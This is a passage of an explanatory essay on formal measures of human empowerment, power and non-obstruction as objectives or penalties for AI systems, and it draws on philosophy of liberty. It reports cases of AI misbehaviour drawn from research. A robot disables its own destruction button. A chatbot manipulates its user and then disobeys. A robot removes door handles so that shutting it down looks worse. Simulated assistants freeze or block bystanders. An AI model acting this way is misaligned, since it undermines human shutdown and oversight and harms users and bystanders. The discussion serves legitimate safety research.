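Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much control an agent has. In the definition given by the review *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, S is the later state of the agent's own sensors and A can be a sequence of actions. An action such as picking up a key can therefore count for what it makes possible a few steps later. But results that the agent never perceives add nothing, so posting a letter would not add to the sender's empowerment unless they eventually learned what happened.

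Empowerment does not depend on goals, and its inventors did not design it to protect people. Their later paper *Keep Your Options Open* (2008) simulated the evolution of sensors, using empowerment as the measure of fitness. The sensors switched from measuring displacement to bearing, although nobody had designed the switch into the model.

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed basing a robot's behaviour towards people on empowerment. Their aims were similar to those of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which require robots to protect humans, obey them and preserve themselves. They demonstrated the idea in small proof-of-principle scenarios. Such a robot would not need an explicit understanding of human language and conventions. Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) contrasts this bottom-up approach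 with attempts to define from the top down how artificial agents should behave.

Empowerment is clearly a better basis for a penalty on constraining people than the spread of outcomes, because an AI can't raise empowerment by adding randomness. But like the entropy form of lost certainty, it misses the harm a robot does by permanently moving every sign one door along.

Heitzig and Potham object more generally that empowerment cannot be clearly interpreted as an ability to attain goals. It also leaves out human error, because the maximum describes the best possible use of the available actions, whoever the person is. They argue that a robot maximising empowerment would therefore offer people as many options as it could and would have no reason to check whether an order was a mistake.

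### From chances to power

Their own measure, goal-attainment power, starts from C(g), the chance that a person who wanted the goal g would reach it, discounted for delay. For one person,

Power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over every goal that the person might have. The exponent ζ (zeta) is the reliability weight. If ζ is 2, a goal that the person would reach 90% of the time counts as 0.81 of a certain goal, and one that they would reach half the time counts as only a quarter.

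Heitzig and Potham's robot tries to increase human power, combined across people and over time. The same quantity would work in an impact penalty, with R as the fall in a person's power compared with the baseline.

Heitzig and Potham chose the formula for C partly for convenience, since it is the simplest of several that meet their conditions. They derive the rest of the measure from seven further conditions.

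Under the first four conditions, power rises with a sum to which each goal contributes f(C), where C is the person's chance of reaching that goal. Only the chances matter, not which goals they belong to, and power rises continuously with each chance. A goal with the same chance in two situations can't affect which situation gives the person more power. Adding a goal that the person can't reach doesn't change their power.

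The fifth is the reliability preference. If some chance of success moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, power must increase. Suppose a person would reach each of two rooms 50% of the time, and a change makes this 60% for one and 40% for the other. With ζ at 1 the total would stay at 1. With ζ at 2 it rises from 0.50 to 0.52, as the condition requires. (Welfare economists usually apply the opposite principle to incomes, and count a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one as an improvement.)

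The next condition is that the ranking of two situations must not change if delay makes every goal equally harder to reach. Heitzig and Potham prove that f(C) must then be proportional to C^ζ, with ζ above 1. A common discount factor γ turns each C^ζ into γ^ζ C^ζ, which multiplies both situations' totals by the same number and preserves their order.

The last condition is the reason for using a logarithm. If someone's life has two parts that don't affect each other, their power over the whole must be the sum of their power over each part. A person who can choose any of four rooms and any of three lunches can reach twelve combinations. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so 2 bits for the rooms and 1.58 bits for the lunches make 3.58 bits.

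When every chance is either 0 or 1, the formula gives the logarithm of the number of goals within reach. The measure therefore adds a preference for reliability to this count, and that preference is open to dispute. Taken to its limit, it ranks one room that always opens above two rooms that each open half the time. That ranking may suit a person who has to plan ahead, but not someone who sometimes needs the room that no longer opens.

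### Why a weight of 2?

The conditions only require ζ to be greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2 mainly by comparing three situations, each with k possible outcomes, where each outcome is a goal.

In the first situation, the person can bring about any outcome with certainty, and their power is log₂ k. In the second, the same outcome happens whatever they do, and their power is 0. In the third, chance picks the outcome, and every outcome is equally likely whatever the person does. Every C is then 1/k, so power is (1 − ζ) log₂ k. Heitzig and Potham describe the first situation as one where the person is all-powerful and nature powerless, and the third as the reverse. They therefore suggest that power in the third should be as far below 0 as it is above 0 in the first, which requires ζ to be 2.

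The symmetry is elegant, but it is a fairly weak reason for a convention, because it has no obvious bearing on how many unreliable options people would accept in exchange for a reliable one.

Heitzig and Potham also relate power to the two entropies. After a little rearranging, their result is

Power ≥ max [H(S) − ζH(S|A)]

When ζ is 1, the right-hand side is empowerment. The inequality holds if the person makes a single choice, the possible outcomes are the only goals, ζ is at least 1, and the person is fully rational, meaning they always take the action most likely to achieve the goal. It can fail if people make mistakes, because mistakes reduce power but not the entropy expression.

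In this expression, the reliability weight ζ also connects the earlier definitions of constraint. If we set ζ to 0, which Heitzig and Potham's conditions forbid, only the spread of outcomes remains, and shuffling the signs looks harmless again. If ζ is very large, even slight uncertainty outweighs any variety people gain from more options. Similarly, the power formula counts every goal the person has any chance of reaching when ζ is 0, and almost only goals the person is certain to reach when ζ is very large.

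### The four rooms with both terms

Suppose the four rooms are the only goals, delay is not discounted and ζ is 2. Without the robot, the person's chance of reaching each room is 1, so the sum is 4 and the person has 2 bits of power. If the robot locks two rooms, the sum is 2 and power is 1 bit. If it shuffles the signs, each chance is ¼, the sum is 4 × 1/16 = ¼ and power is −2 bits. If it shares the corridor, each chance is 0.9, the sum is 4 × 0.81 = 3.24 and power is 1.70 bits.

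| Case | Empowerment | Entropy expression, ζ = 2 | Power, ζ = 2 | Power, ζ = 2, with the corridor as a fifth goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.32 |
| A. Locks two rooms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.58 |
| B. Shuffles the signs | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0.32 |
| C. Shares the corridor | 1.37 | 0.75 | 1.70 | 2.08 |

When the robot recommends a room (case D), power stays at 2 bits as long as a person who wanted a different room would ignore the advice.

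The last column is there because Heitzig and Potham require the set of goals to cover every state of the world, including the one the person is already in. They drop this requirement when they compare power with the entropies. In the corridor, the requirement adds the goal of being there, which the person has already achieved, so every sum increases by 1 and power can't be negative. This weakens the argument for a weight of 2, because the measure's range is no longer symmetric around 0. The order of the cases stays the same.

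With a weight of 2, the power measure gives a loss of 0.30 bits when a robot shares the corridor and 1 bit when it locks two rooms. If we deduct 0.5 points from the robot's task score for each bit lost, it will share the corridor for any gain above 0.15 points but will lock the rooms only for a gain of at least 0.5. This is roughly what we would want from a robot working around people. The entropy form of lost certainty penalised only the sharing, and a strict count of removed options penalised only the locking.

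The result depends on the weight ζ. Sharing the corridor leaves the person with 2 + ζ log₂ 0.9 bits, which is less than the 1 bit left by locking two rooms once ζ exceeds about 6.6. Above that threshold, a robot that had to do one or the other would lock two rooms and stay out of the corridor. Including the corridor as a goal doesn't change the threshold.

With the entropy expression, the threshold is only about 1.6, so at a weight of 2 the robot would prefer to lock the rooms. Part of the difference comes from where a person ends up after missing the right door. If it is always the next room along, the entropy threshold rises to about 2.1, and sharing is again slightly better than locking at a weight of 2. The power measure gives the same result in both versions because it depends only on the chance of success.

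The gap is even wider for rare accidents. If the robot makes the person miss the right room once in a hundred visits, with the mishaps spread evenly, the entropy expression falls by 0.19 bits and power by 0.03. An AI that does anything alongside people will sometimes get in somebody's way, so an objective that penalizes occasional mishaps this heavily would keep it out of most shared activities. This is a good reason to use the power formula rather than the entropy expression, even though the two agree in the simplest cases.

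The auction gives a similar result. Suppose a person can spend at most 80 against one rival and might want either to win or to lose. They can always lose by bidding nothing, and they win 80% of the time if they try. At a weight of 2, they have log₂ (1 + 0.64) = 0.71 bits of power. When an AI joins and bids like the rival, the person's chance of winning falls to 64% and their power to 0.50 bits. Barring them from the auction would remove all 0.71 bits, so the AI's penalty for competing is less than a third of its penalty for excluding them. However, as with the chance version of lost certainty, the penalty for secretly deleting one in five of the person's bids is no larger than the penalty for competing honestly.

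### Which goals, and how capable a person?

The formula treats all goals alike, so its result depends heavily on which goals are listed. Suppose again that the first room has 37 chairs and the other three have one each. Locking those three lowers power from 2 bits to 0 if the goals are rooms, but only from 5.32 bits to 5.21 if the goals are chairs.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the measure can be distorted when some goals have many more variations than others. They suggest deriving the list of goals from what large language models have learned about human goals in general, which would avoid collecting data about particular people. They also suggest making every possible state of the world a goal. This removes the need to write a list, but someone still has to decide how finely the AI's model divides the world into states.

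The other input is a model of how well people pursue their goals. Heitzig and Potham show what it does with a robot that decides how many options to offer. With k options, the person picks the one they want with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where β is higher for people who make fewer mistakes. Each extra option adds a goal but makes all the others a little harder to pick out. Power is highest at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options.

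If β is 3 and ζ is 2, the robot offers 19 options, and the person gets the one they want only 53% of the time. At the best menu size, the chance of success is always close to 1 − 1/ζ, where ζ is the weight. With ζ at 5, the robot would offer five options and the person would succeed 83% of the time. A designer who thinks a success rate of about half is too low therefore has a reason to question a weight of 2, and that reason is more practical than the symmetry argument for choosing it.

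An error in β does more damage. If the robot believes β is 3 but the true value is 2, it still offers 19 options, and the person gets the right one 29% of the time. With six options, they would get it about 60% of the time.

### Non-obstruction

Because power is a sum, a robot can offset one loss with a different gain. If it locks the library and opens two new storerooms, the number of open rooms rises from four to five and power rises from 2 bits to 2.32, even though someone who wants to read is worse off.

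Alexander Turner proposed a test in 2020 that forbids such trades. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if switching it on leaves the person no worse placed for any goal in the set:

V_on(g) ≥ V_off(g) for every g in the set

V(g) is how well the person can expect to do, as measured by goal g, if they pursue g in the way they actually would. Turner reasons that people can't state their objective exactly, so an AI should be safe for a wide range of objectives they might have. Letting people correct or switch off the AI is one way to do this. The test also detects some manipulation. In one of his examples, a shopper asks an AI for help choosing shoes and ends up with blue ones whatever they wanted at the start, so the AI has obstructed them for most of the preferences they could have started with.

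The library robot fails this test, and so does the robot that shares the corridor. The second robot fails for all four rooms, because a 90% chance of reaching a room is less than certainty. A strict reading of non-obstruction therefore makes participation about as difficult as the lost-certainty definition did. Turner allows for a small margin. If the person must keep at least 98% of the value of every goal, the robot can use the corridor as long as the person reaches the right room at least 98 times in 100.

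A critic of the test argued that its result depends too much on how it models the person. If the model assumes that people always pursue their goals well, an AI can pass by making a change that helps people who make no mistakes, even if it badly harms those who do. For example, a robot might shorten the way to every room by opening a route across an unfenced stairwell.

If the model instead allows for mistakes, people without the AI may commit too early to a narrow goal and reach a result that is extremely good for that goal but bad for most others. The AI then has to match that result, even if people would later regret it. In one of the critic's examples, people can't yet tell which of two goals they have, and their current plan serves the first perfectly but the second only 40% as well as it could. The AI knows a plan that is 99% as good for the first goal and much better for the second.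 Telling them about it would probably leave anyone with the first goal 1% worse off, so the strict test forbids it.

Turner agreed that the test protects such results, but doubted that they are common, since people can usually find a reasonable way to pursue whatever goal they have. More fundamentally, he replied that non-obstruction is a way of understanding why we want AI that people can correct, not a rule for choosing an AI's actions. He compared it to Kepler's laws, which are not a plan for getting to the moon. He added that if people pursue their goals badly enough, even a fully correctable AI won't lead to good outcomes. The two agreed that a margin such as the 98% rule would deal with the likely cases, including a loss of 1%.

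This is a fair defence of the idea as an explanation, but it is less useful to a designer who needs an objective. The objective has to contain some model of the person, and the robot with the overlong menu shows what happens when that model overestimates the person's abilities. The same criticism applies to Heitzig and Potham's measure. They warn that inaccurate models of human behaviour could lead to "wishful thinking".

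### Being able to switch it off

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) analyses non-obstruction in a setting where an AI acts, a person may ask it to shut down, and the AI then decides what to do. The paper considers a given set of changes in the person's values, with the accompanying changes in behaviour. The AI is non-obstructive if, after each of these changes, the person can expect to do at least as well as they would if it shut down.

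An AI is obedient if it is certain to shut down when the person asks. It ensures vigilance if the person always asks it to shut down when their information implies that this would be better than letting it continue. Carey and Everitt prove that an AI with both properties never obstructs the person under any change that leaves them vigilant, and that any AI which passes this test must have both properties.

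Correctly guessing what people want is not enough. In one example, a chatbot has worked out the user's values and shuts down whenever it should, but it manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, the expected result would be −1, compared with 0 for a chatbot that shut down.

Non-obstruction is also not enough to make an AI safe to switch off, because Carey and Everitt compare keeping the AI running with shutting it down after it has already changed things. For example, the corridor robot could remove the handles from all four doors and then open only two of them on request. If it shuts down, no door opens, so the person is never better off without it and has no reason to ask for a shutdown. The robot would fail Turner's original test, because two rooms are worse than the four available before anyone switched it on.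 To rule out such cases, Carey and Everitt add a third property, caution, which requires that shutting the AI down would leave the person no worse off than a neutral level.

The paper concedes that vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true utility function. A designer who knew that function could build an AI to maximise it. The paper suggests two rough substitutes for caution, attainable utility preservation and the future-task method, which favour small or reversible effects.

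Heitzig and Potham's robot could become indispensable too, since it raises people's power by helping them. In their numerical example, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot running and 90 without it. The robot leaves its pause button working if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in eleven, but it disables the button that would destroy it unless the risk is negligible. To discourage dependence, they suggest making the robot's model of the world include a small, constant chance that the robot stops working, which would give it a reason to keep people able to manage without it.

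## When people's options conflict: disorder, rules and bystanders

So far, the person in the corridor has mostly shared it only with the robot. When several people use the same rooms, each person's options depend on limits on what the others can do.

Suppose twenty people each have an office, and an AI controls the doors. With every door unlocked, each person can enter all twenty rooms, which makes 400 options. If the AI locks the offices and gives each person only the key to their own, 20 options remain. An AI that minimises a penalty for removing options will therefore leave the doors unlocked. If a colleague then walks off with Ann's laptop, Ann loses the option of working, but the AI's penalty stays at zero because the colleague removed that option.

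Contracts and queues have the same problem. Suppose people buy second-hand bicycles through an AI that holds the buyer's money until the bicycle arrives. Holding the money removes the buyer's option of taking it back. If the AI returns it on request to avoid the penalty, sellers will stop sending bicycles. At a clinic, an AI that won't turn away anyone who pushes in will end up serving the pushiest patients first. An AI can cause this disorder just by refusing to enforce rules, even if its objective doesn't reward disorder.

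Designers could make the AI count options that anyone removes, including the colleague who took the laptop. The AI would then have a reason to lock Ann's door, but it would have to weigh her laptop against nineteen other people's access to her office.

### Two drivers at a junction

Two drivers on crossing roads reach a junction at the same moment, and each can go or wait. If each goes half the time, independently of the other, both go in a quarter of cases and crash. In another quarter both wait, and in the remaining half one goes while the other waits. If they keep choosing this way until somebody moves, a third of these meetings end in a crash.

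Traffic lights permit each driver only one move at a time, going on green or waiting on red. This halves the number of moves open to each driver and cuts the spread of outcomes from 2 bits (four equally likely combinations) to 0. But both drivers always get across safely within two turns, which happens only half the time without lights, even if the second driver always goes as soon as the road is clear.

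Goal-attainment power, which adds up a person's chances of reaching different goals, gives a different result from the count. Suppose there are three possible goals, and one driver pursues one of them as well as possible while the other keeps choosing at random.

| Goal | Chance without lights | Chance if the first light is green | Chance if the first light is red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safely across after one turn | 50% | 100% | 0% |
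| Safely across within two turns | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Still waiting after one turn | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The 75% comes from waiting once. Half the time the other driver goes and leaves the road clear, and the other half of the time the driver takes a 50% risk on the second turn. With a reliability weight of 2, the squared chances add up to 1.81 without lights and to 2 with them, whichever driver gets the first green. Each driver's power rises from 0.86 bits to 1 bit.

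The result depends on the weight given to reliability. If it is below about 1.5, the lights reduce both drivers' power. However, these three goals leave out everything else a driver loses in a crash, so they understate the case for lights.

An AI that operates traffic lights may still choose not to use them. If its baseline is doing nothing and its penalty counts forbidden moves, it incurs a penalty every time it shows red and none for leaving the lights dark.

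Charles Taylor objected to this kind of counting in his essay "What's Wrong with Negative Liberty" (1979) by comparing Britain with communist Albania. Albania had banned religion but had far fewer traffic lights per head. Traffic lights stop people many times a day, and most people worship less often than that, so a plain count of restricted acts could make Albania the freer country. Taylor concluded that we have to judge which restrictions matter.

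### Can restrictions add to freedom?

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people gain from mutual restriction. He imagined people without a government, each with a right to everything, even to one another's bodies. Nobody could have more liberty than this, but it is worth very little, because a person who plants a field can't count on harvesting it. Hobbes thought people should give up this right if others do too, and keep only as much liberty against others as they would allow others against themselves. He still regarded law as a restraint on liberty, but one that gives people peace in return.

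John Locke went further in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He defined freedom as being free from restraint and violence by other people, and argued that law, properly understood, enlarges it, since "where there is no law, there is no freedom." Hobbes would see the traffic lights as a worthwhile loss of liberty, while Locke would see them as a gain. Their disagreement resembles the one over whether to count a driver's possible moves or measure what the driver can get done.

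Immanuel Kant added a condition about equality in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where a person's freedom is rightful as long as it can coexist with everyone else's under a universal law. He argued that force against someone who violates that freedom is consistent with freedom, because it counters a hindrance to it. Kant's condition would presumably allow lights that alternate between the two roads but not lights that always favour the mayor.

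Restrictions still take away some liberty. Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, quotes Jeremy Bentham on a man whose neighbour has tied him to a tree. A legislator who steps in must cut off some liberty "on one side or the other". Sher therefore evaluates each person's freedom by the outcomes they can achieve given how everyone else will actually behave. In his example, people share a bicycle that is missing a third of the time, so each trip is available with a probability of two-thirds. Suppose the chance that somebody else really needs it at the same moment is only one in six, and it goes missing more often because people keep it in their rooms just in case. A rule against keeping it in your room would then remove an option from everyone but raise the chance of finding it from 67% to 83%.

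The philosopher Hillel Steiner argues that rules can't change the total amount of individual liberty, only who has it. He calls this the Law of Conservation of Liberty. He defines a person as unfree to do something if and only if another person's action makes it impossible. He also holds that two people can't both be free to do exactly the same thing at the same time. Boris Becker and John McEnroe could both compete at Wimbledon in 1990, but they could not both be free to win it. New possessions don't add to the total either. When you put a can of beer in your refrigerator, you become free to fetch it and your neighbour becomes unfree to fetch it.

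*Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 1996), a review of Steiner's book, challenges the step about sharing a freedom. Becker and McEnroe were each free to concede the match, since nobody made conceding impossible for either. The junction raises another difficulty, because if both drivers go and crash, each has stopped the other from crossing, and it is hard to see who gained the liberty they lost.

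If Steiner were right, an AI could not use total liberty to choose between rules. A penalty for reducing the total would be zero for any rule the AI enforced among people, however unequal, unless some liberty passed to the AI itself, for instance because it kept all the keys. The distribution of liberty matters even if the total can change, and the Bleeding Heart Libertarians reviewer observes that Steiner's view at least directs attention to it.

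### Counting only violations of rights

An AI could keep order without a penalty if only violations of rights counted as constraints. Locking Ann's office would then constrain nobody, because her colleagues have no right to go in.

The case for some such distinction is clearest when one person's option is control over another person. In *Libertarianism and Liberty*, the philosopher Matt Zwolinski asks whether the abolition of slavery made the United States freer. *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3* points out that the answer would be easy if abolition had only given new freedoms to the 12% or so of the population who were enslaved. But slave-owners could no longer do things that the law had allowed, so Zwolinski holds that their freedom fell. *Responding to Zwolinski on Freedom* replies that the owners lost only the power to restrict other people's liberty, and that nobody imposed on them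 by taking it away. An AI that counted options neutrally would count the owners' loss against abolition, while an AI that counted violations of rights would not.

Bader, in *Liberty and justice*, sets out the rights-based definition precisely. It sorts actions into three groups:

- You are free to do something if you are under no duty not to do it and no rights-violating constraint prevents you.
- You are unfree to do it if you are under no such duty but a rights-violating constraint prevents you.
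- You are "not-free" to do it if you have a duty not to do it. Stopping you then takes away no liberty, because the act was never part of your liberty. Locke called such acts licence.

If someone lawfully builds a wall across your usual path, you remain free to walk there but are unable to. The definition can also cover constraints that a measure of ability would leave out. In one of Bader's examples, a man who can't walk owns some land, and a neighbour illegally blocks it so that nobody could walk there. The neighbour has made the man unfree without reducing his abilities, so a penalty based on what he can do would be zero.

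The main objection is that the definition assumes the rights are already settled. Bader explains this with an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick. A society starts with an equal distribution of money, and many people pay to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who becomes rich. Restoring equality would mean interfering with voluntary payments, which Nozick took to show that equality conflicts with liberty. But defenders of equality can reply that nobody had a right to make payments that upset the equal distribution, so preventing them restricts no liberty. Each side reaches its conclusion by using a definition of liberty that already assumes its own theory of property.

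An AI with a rights-based penalty would therefore incur no penalty for enforcing whatever rights its designers specified. If they recorded all four rooms as belonging to one tenant, it could permanently lock everyone else out. On the neutral definition, enforcing any distribution of property restricts the people who don't own it. Bader concludes that this makes conflicts between liberty and justice inevitable. That is inconvenient for a designer, but the AI's calculation at least includes the restriction.

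Even a settled list of rights may contain conflicts. Steiner requires rights to be "compossible", meaning that no two of them can ever conflict over who may do what. In one case from the Bleeding Heart Libertarians review, a florist has promised to deliver flowers to a wedding but also has to return the rented van immediately, and can't do both. Steiner would define rights as titles to particular things at particular times, so that no two people hold the same thing at once. The reviewer doubts that anyone could look up such specifications in advance, and thinks it is enough for judges to refine people's rights as conflicts arise. But an AI that controls doors or lights has to act before a judge rules, and if it resolves the conflict itself, it decides what people's rights are.

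Fixed rights do have an advantage over a measure of everyone's options, because they can settle conflicts without comparing people's purposes. The reviewer compares them to the right of way in traffic. A driver who gives way doesn't concede that the other driver's destination matters more, and nobody has to justify their trip at each junction.

### Helping one person at a bystander's expense

Many AI systems work for one of the people present, and the others have no say in what the system does. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied how such an assistant affects a bystander, meaning someone it affects but does not work for. In one of their examples, a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the few meeting rooms, which makes it harder for other people to organise their work. The assistant can do this without meaning any harm or even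 knowing about those people.

They measure the harm with effective empowerment, which is empowerment calculated for the way a person in fact acts, not for the way that would maximise it. Adding this up over time, with later moments counting slightly less, gives a total J. The loss to the bystander is

D = J_ref − J_assistant

where J_assistant is the bystander's total with the trained assistant, and J_ref is the total with an assistant that follows a reference policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). If D is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. In the experiments, the reference assistant acted at random.

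Yang and colleagues also proved a theorem about when this happens. It concerns actions that leave the user better off and the bystander worse off than the reference assistant would. If the trained assistant takes these actions more often than the reference assistant does, and the resulting losses exceed whatever the bystander gains in other ways, the bystander loses overall. For example, if each such action takes at least 0.2 bits from the bystander and the trained assistant takes ten more of them, the bystander ends up worse off unless they gain at least 2 bits elsewhere. The proof is little more than subtraction, because the theorem assumes limits on the losses and gains, but it shows that the danger depends on how often an assistant takes such actions as well as on whether they are available.

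The researchers built Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds, to measure how often this happens. Each world is a 5×5 grid containing a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls, and movable boxes that block the way. The user and the bystander each earn a point on reaching a goal square, and a new goal then appears somewhere else. The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's effective empowerment without knowing the user's goal, and others to infer the goal and help the user reach it. Neither objective took the bystander into account.

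The assistant had one of four levels of capability, each tested in 100 randomly generated layouts. The weakest assistant occupied a square and could only push boxes next to it. The next could also pull them. The third had no body and could move any box at any time, and the fourth could also freeze the bystander for three steps. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

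| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The effect appeared in 27% to 96% of layouts. The two objectives gave statistically similar results for the two weaker assistants but very different results for the two stronger ones. More capability did not always make the effect more common. When the assistant that maximised empowerment could move any box, the rate fell from 56% to 31%, perhaps because it then had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

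The power to freeze the bystander had opposite effects under the two objectives. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander moved at random, so it already allowed for those movements.

In one of the layouts with the greatest losses, an assistant that could only push boxes shoved them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the assistant built a narrow gap out of boxes and stayed in it. In a third, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box but left it there, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

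The last case counts as disempowerment only because the reference policy acts at random. A random assistant will sometimes move the box, so one that never does leaves the bystander worse off by comparison. Leaving the box alone would count as harmless if the reference were an assistant that does nothing. The random reference may also make some assistants look better than they are. If a random assistant can freeze the bystander, it will sometimes do so, and a trained assistant that rarely does will score well by comparison. This could account for part of the 27%.

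The percentages also depend on how the researchers generated the layouts. Their program starts the user in a spot with few exits and puts boxes around it, which gives the assistant something to do but also crowds the grid. Their estimate of empowerment covers three steps and assumes that everyone moves at random after the person's first action. It registers a box already in the way but would probably miss an assistant that was merely ready to put one there. The study is good evidence that helping one person can leave another much worse off without any intention to harm, but it doesn't show how common this is outside such grids.

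As a possible remedy, the researchers trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 other layouts, where each person needed a key before entering the goal. The ordinary empowerment-maximising assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer. The assistant gave the two people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no obvious standard for choosing the weights. With many bystanders, the assistant would also have to know which actions each of them could take.

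### Adding up power across people

A simple sum allows one person's gain to pay for another's loss without limit. Heitzig and Potham designed their formula to prevent this. Writing Iₕ for the goal-attainment power of person h, the combined power is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξIₕ)

where the sum runs over all the people affected, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the robot dislikes inequality.

When ξ is 1 and people can reach each of their goals with certainty, someone with four available rooms contributes ¼ to the sum in the formula and someone with two contributes ½. The robot tries to make this sum small. If Ann and Ben have four rooms each, the sum is ½ and P is 1 bit. Suppose a change leaves Ben with two rooms and gives Ann sixteen. A robot that maximised the sum of individual powers would make the change, because that sum rises from 4 bits to 5. Heitzig and Potham's robot would not, because the sum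 in the formula rises to 0.56 and P falls to 0.83 bits.

They derive the formula from conditions like those they use for one person's power. Two of the conditions are about inequality, and either is enough for the proof when combined with the others. The first is that moving some power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must increase P, as long as it doesn't reverse their positions. The second is that some losses to one person must be too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset. Adding an all-powerful person to the group must also leave P unchanged, which keeps the focus on people who lack power.

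The limit on trade-offs is easiest to see when people have few options left. If Ann and Ben have two rooms each and Ben loses one, his contribution rises from ½ to 1. Ann's can only fall from ½ towards 0, so no number of extra rooms for her can make up for Ben's loss. Trades are easier when people have plenty of options. In an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) calculate that if two people have the same large number of options, the robot can take one from the first if it gives at least two to the second. If the second person already has twice as many options as the first, the robot must give at least five.

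However, this protection weakens as the number of other people grows. Heitzig and Potham prove that reducing one person from 1 bit to 0 can't be made up by raising k others from 1 bit, provided that

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

At ξ = 1, this protection holds against the gains of only one other person. If Ben loses one of his two rooms while two colleagues go from two rooms to five each, the total falls from 1.5 to 1.4 and the robot approves. ξ would have to be about 20 to protect Ben's last choice against the interests of a million people, and the robot would then consider almost only whoever had the least power. Heitzig and Potham admit that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. But at ξ = 1, the value they chose in the earlier paper, the formula protects those rights quite weakly in any sizeable group.

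Oddly, the formula also gives a lower P for a larger population, because every additional person who is not all-powerful adds to the total. One person with four rooms gives a P of 2 bits, and two such people give 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham expect their approach to raise problems of population ethics when used at a very large scale, and this looks like one of them.

They predict, without a formal analysis, how the robot would behave with more than one person. They expect it to follow social norms that generally help people reach their goals. For example, if drivers expect each other to give way to the right, a robot car that ignored the custom would cause collisions and reduce the drivers' power, so the robot would give way too. They think a robot that maximised empowerment instead would ignore such norms. They also expect their robot to be especially reluctant to give anyone the means to harm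 others.

The robot would usually split resources equally between two people. The exception is a resource that is of little use until someone has a lot of it. Suppose there is enough timber for one boat, a boat gives its owner 3 bits of power, and half a boat gives nobody any. An equal split leaves both people at 0 bits, and P is −1. If one person gets all the timber, P is −0.17, so the robot gives it all to one of them. P is the same whichever person gets it. People would probably suggest a coin toss, or sharing the boat.

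Researchers have yet to test much of this. The simulation in the 2025 paper included a robot and only one human, so it involved no trade-offs between different people's options.

### Is the AI that keeps order a constraint?

An AI that locks doors, holds deposits and operates lights constantly restricts people. If it follows Heitzig and Potham's formula, each restriction must add at least as much to what people can achieve as it takes away, with extra weight on those who can achieve least. The lights at the junction are an improvement for both drivers by that measure.

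But the comparison was with drivers who choose at random. Real drivers wave each other through, or give way to the right. If they already have a custom that gets both of them across in two turns, the AI's lights add only a restriction. An AI that uses disorder as its baseline will credit itself with order that people would have kept without it. The better comparison is with the rules people already have, though the AI must then predict how well those rules would work without it.

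The formula also doesn't include the AI's own power. Heitzig and Potham point out that their robot might gain more power than the people it helps, for example by doing research and telling them its findings, some of which only the robot can understand. They consider it debatable whether this is a problem as long as people's power rises too. A bigger problem seems to arise when the AI decides whose options to reduce. Following its formula, it might hold a well-connected driver at a red light so that somebody with fewer options could cross first. Both drivers might accept an alternating light but object to a machine that ranks them on arrival.

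Heitzig and Potham's robot has some reason to avoid this, because people plan better when it commits to known rules. But that reason lasts only as long as the robot calculates that commitment is better. Locke objected to absolute rulers on similar grounds, writing that people who wanted protection from polecats and foxes would be foolish to think themselves safe in being eaten by lions. He wanted rulers to govern by settled, published laws with the consent of the governed. At the junction, that would mean a published timetable for the lights that the AI could not change without the drivers' agreement.

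## Influence that removes no option

A published timetable would limit what an AI can do with traffic lights, but many AI systems affect people mainly by talking to them. In case D, the person follows the robot's recommendation 97% of the time, even though all four rooms stay open.

A count of options and the uncertainty H(S|A) both measure only what follows from a choice, so they miss anything that influences the choice itself.

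Effective empowerment does fall with the advice, from 2 bits to 0.24, because it depends on the choices people actually make. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) makes this quantity the objective of an AI assistant. Such an assistant would have a reason not to make people's choices so uniform.

However, the result depends on how the designers treat the advice. If the robot recommends a different room each morning and chooses all four equally often, the person also visits them equally often. A calculation that pools a year of mornings gives 2 bits, the same as without the robot. But 1.76 of those bits come from the robot's choice of room and only 0.24 from the person. The calculation shows this only if it takes each morning separately and includes the advice as part of the situation.

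Effective empowerment also treats predictable choices as unimportant. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies this to a writing assistant. Under some assumptions, its method trains the assistant to fill in text that the person would predictably have written, because writing it themselves would give them little influence over the result. This is sensible for routine phrases. But in the corridor, once the robot's advice had made someone's choice of room predictable, the same reasoning would imply that the robot could just as well make that choice for them.

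### Did the person change their mind?

To calculate goal-attainment power in case D, designers need a model of how someone who wants the third room would act when the robot recommends the first.

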